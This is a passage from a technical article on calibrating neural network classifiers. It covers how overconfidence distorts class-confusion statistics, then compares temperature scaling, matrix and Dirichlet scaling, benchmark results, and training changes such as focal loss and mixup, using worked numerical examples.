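This happens because sharpening removes far more from lopsided outputs than from near ties. For an input with only two plausible classes, cubing has this effect on the product:

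| True split | True product | After cubing | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 100% |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.240 | 0.176 | 73% |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.068 | 32% |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.015 | 9% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.0014 | 1.5% |

An overconfident network's matrix is therefore close to a count of the images on which two classes nearly tie. Two classes that people confuse mildly on thousands of images can rank below two that they confuse badly on a few dozen.

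Overconfidence has to be corrected in each image's probabilities before averaging, for instance by dividing the logits by a temperature of 3. Multiplying the averaged matrix by a constant leaves every ratio between entries unchanged, and any other increasing function applied to all the entries would keep the 2.5 entry larger than the 0.12 entry. The averaged entries no longer contain the information needed to correct them. A car–truck total of 0.12 could come from 90 images at 0.9 and 0.1, as here, or from a collection in which about one car image in 180 is an even split and the rest are certain. In the second collection, 0.12 would be the correct total, because cubing changes neither even splits nor certainties.

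Confident mistakes also nearly vanish from the matrix. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) use a version of this matrix for training in *Minimum Class Confusion for Versatile Domain Adaptation*, and show a lamp that their network classified as a bike with high confidence. Its confusion value was 0.011, compared with 0.848 for an image on which the network split its probability between calculator and phone. They count this as an advantage because a wrong prediction then does little harm to their training, but it is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know which classes a network mixes up.

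### What labels would show

Nobody needs labels to compute M, which is much of its appeal. To find out when it can stand in for labelled data, compare it with a second table that does use them:

T_ab = (1/n) Σ_i y_a(x_i) p_b(x_i)

Here y is the one-hot label, so row a of T collects the probabilities the network assigned to each class on inputs labeled a. The off-diagonal entries are the probabilities assigned to wrong classes.

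Under full calibration, the expected value of T equals M. In a group of inputs that all receive the same output vector v, a share v_a have label a, and the network gives class b probability v_b on every input in the group. The average of y_a p_b within the group is therefore v_a v_b, which is also what the group contributes to M. The same is true for every other output vector.

For an overconfident network they come apart. Suppose that many annotators label the dusk photograph, so that the labels follow the true distribution while the network's output stays the same:

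| Label | Class receiving the probability | M (no labels) | T (with labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | truck | 0.0416 | 0.0305 |
| truck | car | 0.0416 | 0.2390 |
| car | dog | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| dog | car | 0.0003 | 0.0478 |
| truck | dog | 0.00002 | 0.00009 |
| dog | truck | 0.00002 | 0.0022 |
| off-diagonal mass | | 0.084 | 0.320 |

The outputs alone suggest that 8% of the probability goes to the wrong class, but the real figure is 32%. Most of the difference comes from cases where the label is truck and the network still gives car a probability of 0.956. T is also asymmetric, with a car-truck entry of 0.239 in one direction and 0.031 in the other. M is symmetric by construction, so a large, persistent asymmetry in T is evidence against full calibration. Neither table recovers the true mass of 0.445, because even T uses the network's distorted probabilities.

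Class-wise calibration, which is weaker than full calibration, is enough for the diagonal. It requires that, for each class a taken separately, a share p of the inputs where a gets probability p belong to a. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the sum of squared probabilities "predicted accuracy". This is the expected accuracy if the network guessed by drawing a class at random from its output probabilities and the labels followed those same probabilities. Under class-wise calibration, it equals, on average, the real accuracy of such random guesses. Kirsch and Gal point out that a top-class calibration error of zero would not guarantee this equality. For the dusk photograph, the predicted accuracy is 0.916 and the real one is 0.680.

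Class-wise calibration makes the total off-diagonal mass right, but individual entries can still be wrong. For example, suppose a network sees three equally common kinds of image. It gives 0.5 each to car and truck on the first kind, to truck and dog on the second, and to dog and car on the third. The label is always car for the first kind, truck for the second and dog for the third. Whenever the network gives a class 0.5, that class is the label half the time, so class-wise calibration is perfect. Both tables have an off-diagonal mass of 0.5. But between car and truck, M has 0.083 in each direction, whereas T has 0.167 for images labelled car and 0 for images labelled truck.

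There is some evidence that the totals can be equal in practice, though for groups of networks. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random seeds and counted how often the two predicted different classes on unlabelled test images. If each class's probability is the share of training runs that predict it, this disagreement rate is exactly an off-diagonal mass. They prove that it equals the average test error if those shares are class-wise calibrated. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. The two were even closer for pairs trained on different data.

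Kirsch and Gal object that the argument is circular, because checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels, and those labels would give the test error directly. Kirsch and Gal also found that the groups of networks were worse calibrated on inputs where their members disagreed more, which are the inputs that matter most. The objection applies at least as strongly to M from a single network, since single networks are more often overconfident than groups.

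M differs from the ordinary confusion matrix, which counts only the class that the network picks. A network that reported the true distribution for the dusk photograph would always pick car and be wrong 30% of the time, but the off-diagonal mass of M would be 0.445. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) similarly notes that tables like T may not converge to the ordinary confusion matrix even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated, although they estimate it better when labelled examples are scarce.

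The ordinary confusion matrix can also be estimated without labels. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) describes how to do this for two classes. Each object that the classifier assigns to class 1 with probability p adds p to the expected true positives and 1 − p to the expected false positives. The method takes calibrated probabilities as input, because overconfident ones would make it predict too few errors. For 100 dusk photographs, the overconfident probabilities would predict 4.4 errors, while the true probabilities would predict 30. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore recalibrates the probabilities separately for each predicted class before estimating class-specific measures from them.

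### From variation within inputs to variation between them

A proper covariance shows where the missing ambiguity goes. Draw a label for one input from the distribution p and write it as a one-hot vector y, whose components are called indicators. Their covariance matrix is

Cov(y) = diag(p) − p pᵀ

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The variance of class k is p_k(1 − p_k), and the covariance of two different classes is −p_a p_b. It is negative because a label of car rules out a label of truck. Apart from the sign, these covariances are the off-diagonal entries of M for one input, and the variances add up to 1 − Σ p_k², the off-diagonal mass.

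Duan, Caffo and colleagues (2023), in *Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, use this matrix for almost the same reason as here. Entropy gives one number for a whole image, so it can't show that a network hesitates between automobile and truck and has no doubt about cat or dog. They divide each covariance by the two standard deviations to get a correlation in the strict sense. For the indicators of two classes, this works out as

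corr(a, b) = −√( p_a p_b / ((1 − p_a)(1 − p_b)) )

For the dusk photograph, the covariance of car and truck shrinks from −0.175 under the true distribution to −0.042 under the overconfident output, while their correlation strengthens from −0.88 to −0.996, close to its limit of −1. The network assigns dog so little probability that a label other than car would almost certainly be truck. The indicators for car and truck therefore almost always sum to one, and two indicators that always do so have a correlation of exactly −1. The correlation of car and dog weakens from −0.35 to −0.09. With further sharpening, the correlation between the top two classes approaches −1 and that of every other pair approaches zero. The claim that overconfidence weakens class correlations is thus true of the products in M but not of the strict correlation between the two leading classes.

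Over a whole dataset, labels vary for two reasons. An ambiguous image could get different labels, and different images show different things. The law of total covariance adds the two:

Cov(Y) = E[diag(p) − p pᵀ] + Cov(p)

The first term is the average covariance within inputs, and the second is the covariance of the probabilities across inputs. Their total is diag(π) − π πᵀ, where π is the vector of average class probabilities. Because the total depends only on π, two networks with the same average probabilities have the same total, even if one is more confident. If overconfidence leaves π unchanged, any amount it subtracts from the first term is therefore added to the second.

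Suppose half the images in a collection have true probabilities of 0.7 for car and 0.3 for truck, and the other half have the reverse. Cubing these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.927 for the likelier class and 0.073 for the other. Each class still averages one half across the collection, so the variances of the two class indicators still sum to 0.50. Under the true probabilities, 0.42 of this is variation within images and 0.08 is variation between them. Under the overconfident outputs, 0.135 is within images and 0.365 is between them. Every image is ambiguous, but the outputs make the collection look like a mixture of fairly clear cars and fairly clear trucks.

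Overconfident networks often get the averages about right, at least on their training data. The last layer normally adds an adjustable constant to each logit, and the derivative of the average training loss with respect to the constant for class k is the average of p_k − y_k. When training brings this derivative to zero, the average probability of each class matches its frequency in the training set, even if every output is far too confident. The averages may not match on new data, and sharpening the outputs can shift them. In a collection of only dusk photographs, sharpening would raise the average for car from 0.70 to 0.956 and shrink the total covariance.

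*Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* and *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) apply the same law to a different split, treating the label distribution of a single input as unknown. If θ is the probability of a class, the average of θ(1 − θ) over the plausible values of θ measures aleatoric uncertainty for that class, and the variance of θ measures epistemic uncertainty. In the network that Duan and colleagues use, the two parts have the same ratio for every pair of classes, so the split gives no further information about which classes the network confuses.

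Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, estimate the epistemic part by running a network many times on one input with randomly varied weights. A strongly negative covariance between two classes means that probability shifts between them across runs. Near-certain outputs distort this measure too, because the variance of a probability with mean μ cannot exceed μ(1 − μ), however much the runs differ in their logits. For dog, the ceiling is 0.0475 at the true probability of 0.05 and only about 0.00035 at the network's probability. Toure and Stephens therefore divide each class's variance by 2μ. In a test on retinal photographs, the model referred its most uncertain cases and kept the rest. Compared with ranking cases by plain variance, ranking them by the adjusted measure for the serious grades of disease reduced the risk of missing such disease among the kept cases by 56.2%.

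### One label per input cannot settle the split

Full calibration makes M agree with labelled data, but individual outputs can still be wrong about how ambiguous an input is, as in the earlier mix of dusk photographs and unmistakable cars. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a 50% chance that a bone will need a cast. The X-rays with that prediction may all be truly ambiguous, or half may show bones that clearly need a cast and half bones that clearly don't, with the model unable to tell them apart. The prediction is calibrated in both cases, and data with only one label per X-ray can't distinguish between them.

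In the second case, the off-diagonal mass is 0.5 for the outputs and zero for the true label distributions. A fully calibrated network can err only by overestimating this mass. Each of its outputs is the average of the label distributions of the inputs that receive it, and the sum of squares of an average distribution is never greater than the average of the individual sums of squares. Its off-diagonal mass is therefore at least the true one. In the mix of dusk photographs and unmistakable cars, the calibrated outputs give a mass of 0.261, while the true mass is 0.223. Overconfidence lowers the mass, so an overconfident network that also gives the same output to images with different label distributions could have the right mass by accident.

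A second, independent label for each input resolves the ambiguity. Two doctors will disagree on about half of the X-rays if all are ambiguous, and on none if all are clear. More generally, the average of y_a y′_b over pairs of labels y and y′ for the same input estimates the average product of the true probabilities of a and b, without using a network. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) develops this idea by training models to predict pairs of labels. The two labels must be independent given the input and come from the same distribution, so labels from doctors who have conferred can't be used.

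Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to any number of labels per input, and show that two are enough when the measure of uncertainty is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. The off-diagonal mass is therefore the measure of ambiguity that takes about the fewest labels to check. It still requires a second label for the same input, which is impossible for many medical outcomes because each patient has only one outcome.

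### What top-class calibration misses

Most published results concern top-class calibration, partly because calibration error is easier to estimate from a single number per output, as *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) notes. Top-class calibration can also be the right choice for the task. *RCProb* (2026), which extracts readable rules from groups of decision trees, treats top-class ECE as the more direct measure of the confidence displayed with a rule. It adds class-wise ECE, which bins the probabilities of every class and averages the gaps over classes, to check the other probabilities.

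The top class's probability alone gives little information about the correlations. Suppose we correct the network's output for the dusk photograph by lowering the probability of car to 0.70 and dividing the remaining 0.30 between truck and dog in the network's original proportions. The output becomes (0.70, 0.298, 0.002), and its off-diagonal mass is 0.421, close to the true 0.445. But the car–truck entry is still 125 times the car–dog entry, when it should be 5 times.

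Real networks show the same kind of gap. In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) corrected a 32-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a single temperature and then tested its calibration. At the 1% level, the test did not reject top-class calibration (p = 0.017) but did reject class-wise calibration (p < 0.0001). The probabilities for one class were off in the same direction in every bin, and those for another were off in the opposite direction. Errors like these can cancel when a test pools all the top predictions.

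The correlations can be wrong even when the network is not overconfident. Suppose a network swaps the truck and dog probabilities for every dusk photograph, giving (0.70, 0.05, 0.25) instead of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). It predicts car with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, so its top-class ECE is zero. The off-diagonal mass is still 0.445 because the squares are the same three numbers in a different order. But the car–truck entry is now 0.035 and the car–dog entry is 0.175, and the strict correlations have also swapped, to −0.35 and −0.88.

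Several other checks would reveal the error. Class-wise ECE is 0.133, because the probabilities of truck and dog are each off by 0.20. Vaicenavicius and colleagues propose checking simpler problems derived from the full output, such as the calibration of the two largest probabilities. Here the second largest, dog at 0.25, would be right only 5% of the time. The expected log loss rises from 0.746 with the true distribution to 1.068 with the network's probabilities, because a quarter of the labels are truck and the network gave truck only 0.05.

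## Temperature scaling and other corrections

If overconfidence were always pure sharpening, one number would be enough to undo it. Temperature scaling looks for that number. Guo and colleagues proposed it as a calibration method in 2017, and it is still the usual first choice. It needs some labelled examples that the network has not trained on, and it has three steps:

1. Freeze the network and compute its logits for every held-out example.
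2. Find the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on those examples when T divides all the logits before the softmax.
3. Divide the logits of every later input by the same T.

A temperature T below one sharpens the probabilities, while a temperature above one flattens them, and as T grows without limit the probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K. The search for T takes a fraction of a second because T is the only parameter to fit.

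Accuracy can't change, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps the classes in the same order on every input.

### How the held-out labels determine the temperature

It is easier to work with α = 1/T. The total log loss on the held-out examples is

L(α) = Σ_i [ −α z_{i,y_i} + log Σ_k exp(α z_{i,k}) ]

where z_{i,k} is the logit of class k on example i and y_i is the example's label. Write q_{i,k} for the softened probabilities. The derivative is then

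dL/dα = Σ_i [ −z_{i,y_i} + Σ_k q_{i,k} z_{i,k} ]

The second derivative is a sum of variances, which can't be negative, so the loss has a single valley. At the bottom of it,

Σ_i z_{i,y_i} = Σ_i Σ_k q_{i,k} z_{i,k}

The left side adds up the logits of the true classes. The right side adds up the average logit of a label drawn from the softened probabilities. For an overconfident network the right side is too large at T = 1, because the probabilities favour high logits more than the real labels do. (If the network classifies every held-out example correctly, the valley has no bottom.)

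In the dusk photograph example, the held-out data are labels from many annotators, of which 70% are car, 25% truck and 5% dog. The network's logits are 7.917 for car, 4.828 for truck and 0 for dog, so the average logit of the true class is 0.70 × 7.917 + 0.25 × 4.828 + 0.05 × 0 = 6.749.

| T | Output (car, truck, dog) | Average logit under the output | Entropy of the output | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
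| 1 | 0.956, 0.044, 0.0003 | 7.780 | 0.182 | 1.213 |
| 2 | 0.811, 0.173, 0.015 | 7.260 | 0.538 | 0.793 |
| 3 | 0.700, 0.250, 0.050 | 6.749 | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| 4 | 0.625, 0.289, 0.086 | 6.342 | 0.864 | 0.762 |

The two sides of the equation are equal at T = 3, the best temperature. As Guo and colleagues point out, the same equation implies that the average entropy of the outputs at this temperature equals the network's actual log loss on the held-out data. But the equation constrains only a total over all the held-out data, so the probabilities for single classes, pairs of classes and individual images can all still be wrong if their errors cancel.

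In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023), Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues tried the simpler rule of choosing T so that average confidence on held-out data equals accuracy. Across eight image classifiers, the resulting temperatures were within 0.14 of those chosen by minimizing log loss, which ranged from 1.07 to 2.14. The highest log loss temperature was for a VGG19 on CIFAR-100, whose ECE fell from 19.9% to 5.3% with log loss and to 4.8% with the simpler rule. So some error at particular confidence levels can remain even when average confidence equals accuracy on the held-out data.

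### What one temperature repairs

Setting T = 3 exactly recovers the true probabilities for the dusk photograph, because the network's only error was to cube them, which multiplies the logits by three. If the network does this on every image, the same T corrects every image, and the class-correlation matrix is also correct. Finding this T by fitting it to held-out labels assumes that the labels are drawn from the label distribution. With majority-vote labels, the fitted temperature would be lower.

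Now suppose the network had given truck and dog the same probability, with an output of (0.956, 0.022, 0.022). Their logits are equal and stay equal after division by any T. The best temperature, about 2.45, gives (0.70, 0.15, 0.15). The confidence is now correct, and the avoidable part of the Brier score has dropped by 83%, from 0.118 to 0.020. But the car–truck entry of the matrix is 0.105 when it should be 0.175, and the car–dog entry is also 0.105, three times the correct value of 0.035.

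### Is miscalibration low dimensional?

Guo and colleagues compared a single temperature with more flexible corrections. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all K logits plus an offset. Histogram binning treats each class as a separate yes-or-no problem. It groups similar probabilities, replaces each with the class's observed frequency in its group, and rescales the results to sum to one. Isotonic regression is similar, but it fits the group boundaries to the data and never turns a higher score into a lower probability.

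Their results for the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, with 5,000 held-out images for fitting, were:

| Correction | ECE | Test error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.53% | 27.83% | 1.498 |
| One temperature | 1.26% | 27.83% | 1.044 |
| Vector scaling | 1.32% | 27.82% | 1.049 |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 38.77% | 2.564 |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 34.78% | 1.438 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 28.41% | 1.207 |

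A single temperature worked best, and matrix scaling made calibration much worse. Vector scaling used nearly the same multiplier for every class, so it was almost equivalent to temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that "network miscalibration is intrinsically low dimensional". They added that any correction with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small held-out set, even with regularisation.

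This was good practical advice for 2017, but as a claim about networks it goes further than the evidence. Matrix scaling for 100 classes has 10,100 parameters, about two for every held-out image, so its failure reflects a shortage of data and is little evidence about whether errors between classes exist. ECE is also a poor test for such errors because it measures only the top class. On CIFAR-10, where matrix scaling needs only 110 parameters, it had the lowest log loss of all the methods on two of the five networks (0.205 against 0.210 for a single temperature on the ResNet). Its ECE there was slightly higher than with a single temperature.

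*Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) found a bigger difference between temperature scaling and matrix scaling than earlier work had. For a 101-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, one temperature reduced the log loss from 0.64 to 0.38, and matrix scaling reduced it to 0.28. On CIFAR-100, the matrix fit did not converge. The error therefore seems to have dimensions that one temperature can't correct, and the difficulty is finding enough data to estimate them.

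There is also a theoretical reason to use corrections more flexible than temperature scaling. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, consider a classifier whose score is normally distributed within each of two classes. If the two variances differ, the right correction is quadratic in the score. Suppose the classes are equally common, and scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 in class 1, and mean −1 and standard deviation 2 in class 0. A score of 1 then means a 77% chance of class 1, but a score of 3 means only 67%, because scores in class 0 are more spread out. Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because it never gives a higher score a lower probability. With more than two classes, matrix scaling is sufficient if all the classes have the same covariance matrix. Otherwise, the correction again needs quadratic terms.

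### Corrections that can change the relations between classes

How much a correction can do for the class correlations depends on what determines the ratio of two corrected probabilities. For classes a and b,

temperature: log(q_a / q_b) = (z_a − z_b) / T

vector: log(q_a / q_b) = v_a z_a − v_b z_b + b_a − b_b

matrix: log(q_a / q_b) = Σ_j (W_aj − W_bj) z_j + b_a − b_b

Temperature scaling shrinks the log ratios between class probabilities by the same factor. Vector scaling can break a tie between truck and dog by raising the truck logit for every image, but the ratio between them still depends only on their own two logits. Matrix scaling can also use the logits of other classes, so the ratio of truck to dog can depend on whether the image looks like a car.

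Matrix scaling can correct some errors that vector scaling can't. Suppose a network classifies images as car, truck, dog or cat. On blurred cars, it gives 0.70 to car, 0.14 each to truck and dog, and 0.02 to cat. On blurred cats, it gives 0.70 to cat, 0.14 each to truck and dog, and 0.02 to car. Annotators who don't choose car for the blurred cars mostly choose truck, and those who don't choose cat for the blurred cats mostly choose dog. Vector scaling, applied to the logarithms of these probabilities, must give truck and dog the same ratio on both kinds of image, because it adjusts each class's score using only that class's own probability. Matrix scaling can add 0.45 times the logarithm of car's probability to truck's score, and 0.45 times the logarithm of cat's probability to dog's score. Truck then becomes about five times as probable as dog on the blurred cars, and dog about five times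 as probable as truck on the blurred cats.

Kull and colleagues introduced Dirichlet calibration in 2019. It has the same form as matrix scaling but always starts from log probabilities. They derived it by assuming that the network's output vectors for each true class follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probability vectors, and applying Bayes' rule. To limit overfitting on deep networks, they penalised the squared off-diagonal weights and offsets but not the diagonal weights. They report that with this penalty, both Dirichlet calibration and matrix scaling often beat temperature scaling, including in cases with 100 classes, which contradicts the 2017 remark about regularisation.

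On a network that reads house numbers, one of Dirichlet calibration's larger off-diagonal weights raised the probability of the digit 2 whenever 8 had a high probability, and the network made 26 fewer confusions between the two. Temperature scaling can't correct such confusions because it doesn't change which class has the highest probability. However, on the Wide ResNet whose temperature-scaled outputs failed the class-wise calibration test, Dirichlet calibration lowered class-wise ECE only from 0.1857 to 0.1795, though the test's p-value rose to 0.016.

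Structured matrix scaling, from the 2025 paper by Berta and colleagues, tries to let the amount of data decide how complex the correction should be. It fits one temperature first, so that the logits of confident and hesitant networks are on a similar scale. Then it fits a weight matrix

W = I + diag(v) + M

plus offsets b, where I is the identity matrix and M has only off-diagonal entries. If v, M and b are all zero, nothing is left but the temperature. Each of the three groups of parameters has its own penalty:

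penalty on a group = λ · (number of parameters in the group)^ρ / n^τ · (norm of the group)

Here n is the number of held-out examples, and λ, ρ and τ are settings chosen in advance. With 100 classes, M has 9,900 entries and v has 100, so with ρ = 1 and equal λ the penalty on M is 99 times as heavy as the penalty on v. The off-diagonal weights therefore move away from zero only if the data strongly support it. All the penalties weaken as n grows.

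### The CalArena benchmark

The papers above tested different methods on different networks, so their results are hard to compare. In *CalArena*, published in May 2026, Berta and colleagues tested dozens of corrections on nearly 2,000 pairs of a dataset and a trained model. For each pair, they measured how much each correction improved the Brier score on test data. They then ranked the corrections, along with the uncorrected model, by win rate, which is the share of the others that each one beat on a pair, averaged over all pairs.

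Structured matrix scaling ranked first among the methods for more than two classes. Its win rate was close to 0.95 on image classifiers, where the uncorrected model scored below 0.2, and close to 0.7 on a large collection of older models for tabular data. On a smaller collection of newer tabular models, where most datasets had few classes, it performed about as well as two other methods. A version with only the diagonal weights and offsets ranked second overall, and ordinary vector scaling ranked third. Plain matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration were hardly better than scaling with a single temperature.

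All three matrix methods have K(K+1) parameters, so the difference between them must come from the penalty. Flexible corrections do overfit, as Guo and colleagues said, but regularisation can prevent it, contrary to their claim. The strong results of the two vector methods suggest, however, that much of the benefit comes from treating individual classes differently, and win rates don't measure how much the off-diagonal weights add.

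The results call for some caution because the team behind the benchmark also invented the winning method, although they have published the code and the predictions. Only 28 of the multiclass experiments involve images, and eight of those are on ImageNet. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a full matrix has about a million parameters, so the team left out all the matrix methods there. Ensemble temperature scaling did best on ImageNet. It averages the softened output, the original output and a uniform distribution, using fitted weights. It treats every class alike, so it can't separate truck and dog when their probabilities are tied either.

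Methods that correct each class separately did well with three classes but fell behind as the number of classes rose. This may be partly because the final rescaling can distort the ratios between the corrected classes. Binning methods scored well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. In the 2017 table, for example, histogram binning cut ECE to 2.66% but raised the test error by seven percentage points.

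### When classes overlap

All these methods adjust the network's outputs, so they can use only the information that remains in them. Chidambaram and Ge (2023) proved in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* that for some networks even the best possible temperature fails badly. This holds even if the temperature is chosen with full knowledge of the true label distributions, which engineers don't have in practice.

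Their theorem concerns networks that have memorised single labels. On every training example, the labelled class's logit must exceed all the others by more than log K, and the other logits must lie within a constant of each other. The labelled class's logit must also change little close to the training examples. The classes must be roughly balanced, and a fixed proportion of them must overlap with a few others, meaning that the same inputs can carry either label. If s is the share of a class that lies in the overlap, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the softened output is at least a constant times

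(s − 1/K) log K

Suppose there are 100 classes and annotators split evenly between car and truck on a certain kind of image. The network has memorised one label for each such image in its training set. A new image that resembles one labelled car gets a high logit for car, and equal logits for truck and the 98 classes that nobody would choose. Softening the prediction therefore raises the probabilities of all 99 equally. The best temperature gives car 0.5 and truck about 0.005. The expected log loss is 2.99, compared with 0.69 for the true distribution and 4.61 for a uniform guess. The excess over the true distribution is 2.30, or half the logarithm of 99. This excess and that of a uniform guess both grow logarithmically with the number of classes, which is why Chidambaram and Ge call temperature scaling "no better than random".

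The worst-case result depends heavily on the assumption that the remaining logits are close together, which in effect means the network has learned nothing about which wrong class is plausible. Chidambaram and Ge support the first condition by showing that the two highest logits in trained networks are far apart, averaging 18.6 and 5.5 on CIFAR-100, but they don't report the spread of the others. A network that still ranks truck far above dog, like the one in the dusk example, falls outside the worst case.

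Their experiments are less convincing than the proof. In one, they drew two classes from overlapping normal distributions in 300 dimensions and trained on 4,000 points. As the overlap increased, the log loss after temperature scaling rose from 0.26 to 3.73 and then 4.30. But a very high temperature turns any two-class output into an even split, which has a log loss of 0.69, so a temperature that actually minimised the loss on similar held-out data could hardly do much worse than that.

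The image experiments have the same problem. In all nine, temperature scaling lowered the log loss by about 9%, whether the loss started at 0.76 or 8.78, and six of the nine results were still worse than a uniform guess. This suggests that the search for T stopped far too early. The theorem doesn't depend on the search, so it is unaffected, but the experiments probably exaggerate how badly temperature scaling fails. The networks were also trained to zero error without the usual regularisation, which makes them an especially hard case.

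### Changed data and temperatures for single inputs

A temperature fitted on one kind of image may be wrong for another. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, tested a ResNet on CIFAR-10 images and on versions with added noise, blur, weather effects and other damage. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 71% on the damaged images. A single temperature, fitted on clean images, reduced ECE from 3.75% to 1.41% on clean test images, but only from 18.48% to 12.72% on the damaged ones. The network's confidence fell much less than its accuracy, and a fixed temperature can't correct a gap that depends on the damage.

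Different inputs can need different temperatures even without any such change. Suppose the true distribution is (0.80, 0.20) for every image in a collection. The model outputs exactly this for half the images, but for the other half it outputs the cubed and renormalized probabilities, (0.985, 0.015). The first half needs T = 1 and the second needs T = 3. The best single temperature is about 2.37, which changes the probability of the first class to 0.64 for the first half and 0.85 for the second, so the outputs are now wrong for every image.

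Joy and colleagues predict a separate temperature, T, for each input. A small extra network measures how well the frozen classifier's features fit the typical pattern for each class, and predicts T from those measurements. Training on held-out data with the log loss lowers T for inputs the classifier got right and raises it for inputs it got wrong. Images between classes tend to get higher temperatures than images close to the centre of their class.

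The improvement was clearest on harder datasets. For a ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, ECE fell from 8.92% to 7.64% with one temperature and to 4.51% with separate temperatures. On damaged CIFAR-10 images it fell only to 10.86%, and on damaged CIFAR-100 images the two approaches were practically equal, at 11.69% and 11.78%. All these figures concern only the top class. For the class-correlation matrix, separate temperatures could restore the balance between images that the network has sharpened by different amounts, which a single temperature can't do. Within one image, they still keep the order of the classes, and tied classes, such as truck and dog, stay tied.

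### Changing the training instead

If training has already erased the difference between truck and dog, the remedy has to come earlier. One common option is focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the label:

focal loss = −(1 − p_y)^γ log p_y

With γ = 0, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. For the dusk photograph, which the network labels car with probability 0.956, setting γ = 2 makes the push on car's logit about 175 times weaker than under cross-entropy, so training nearly stops making the network more confident about examples it already gets right. Kalampalikis and colleagues describe focal loss as cross-entropy plus a reward for high entropy, and group label smoothing with it.

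Focal loss is not a proper score. If the true split between two classes is 0.70 and 0.30, the expected focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest when the network predicts about 0.58 for the first class. This underconfidence offsets the overconfidence that comes from memorising labels, but the two are not guaranteed to cancel. Training on the Brier score, which is proper, avoids this problem. In the experiments by Joy and colleagues, it gave a ResNet on CIFAR-100 an ECE of 4.15% before any correction, compared with 9.39% for cross-entropy. But it also lowered accuracy from 77.9% to 76.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 55.3% to 42.4% on Tiny-ImageNet.

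Mixup trains the network on blends of two training images, for instance 60% of a car and 40% of a truck, with the labels blended in the same proportions. The target is no longer one-hot, so the logits have a finite best value. More importantly for overlapping classes, the blends fill the space between training examples, where a memorising network could otherwise still give one class a probability near 1. Chidambaram and Ge prove that a version of mixup keeps the expected divergence below a constant, regardless of the number of classes or how much they overlap. That version blends d + 1 images at a time for inputs with d dimensions, which is impractical for real photographs, and a constant bound still allows a fair amount of error.

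They used ordinary mixup in their experiments and added label noise by pairing up the classes and switching some labels within each pair. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels switched, mixup had a log loss of 1.77 and an ECE of 0.18. Without mixup, the temperature-scaled network had 5.95 and 0.55. The doubts about their temperatures make the comparison unfair, but 1.77 is also well below the 2.30 of a uniform guess, so mixup did preserve useful information. On house numbers without label noise, mixup did worse, with an ECE of 0.092 against 0.070 for the temperature-scaled network. Mixup also pairs images at random and is as likely to blend a car with a dog as with a truck, so some of the probability it spreads has nothing to do with which classes look alike.

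A method from October 2026 trains the network and its correction together. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis and colleagues treat the correction as a part of the network that learns more slowly than the rest. Both parts use the same cross-entropy and the same training batches, so there is no need for held-out data to fit the correction. In the simplest version, the slow part is just the network's existing last layer, and the only new setting is its learning rate. Their main results for the 101-layer ResNet were:

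| Dataset | Log loss, uncorrected | Log loss, one temperature | Log loss, slow last layer | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, slow last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 90.5% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.98 | 1.78 | 1.08 | 65.0% | 70.5% |

Part of the large gain on CIFAR-100 comes from higher accuracy, so better calibration can't account for all of it. It isn't clear why training the last layer more slowly helps. It may limit the growth of that layer's weights, which makes logits too large, but Kalampalikis and colleagues don't isolate that effect, and the earlier layers could compensate by producing longer feature vectors.

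Joy and colleagues warned that learning a temperature on the training data would fail, because training would keep lowering T for the same reason that it keeps enlarging the logits. The 2026 results partly support this. On a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a jointly learned temperature left the log loss at 0.81, the same as with no correction, while a temperature fitted on held-out data reduced it to 0.76. The slow last layer also reached 0.76, and ordinary matrix scaling reached 0.74.

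Joint training does not solve the problem of changed data either. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, the ResNet with the slow last layer had a log loss of 1.57 and an accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 1.19 and 74.3% for the ordinary ResNet with one temperature. But on damaged CIFAR-100 images and rotated house numbers, the slow last layer had the lower log loss.

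## What the small probabilities know about class similarity

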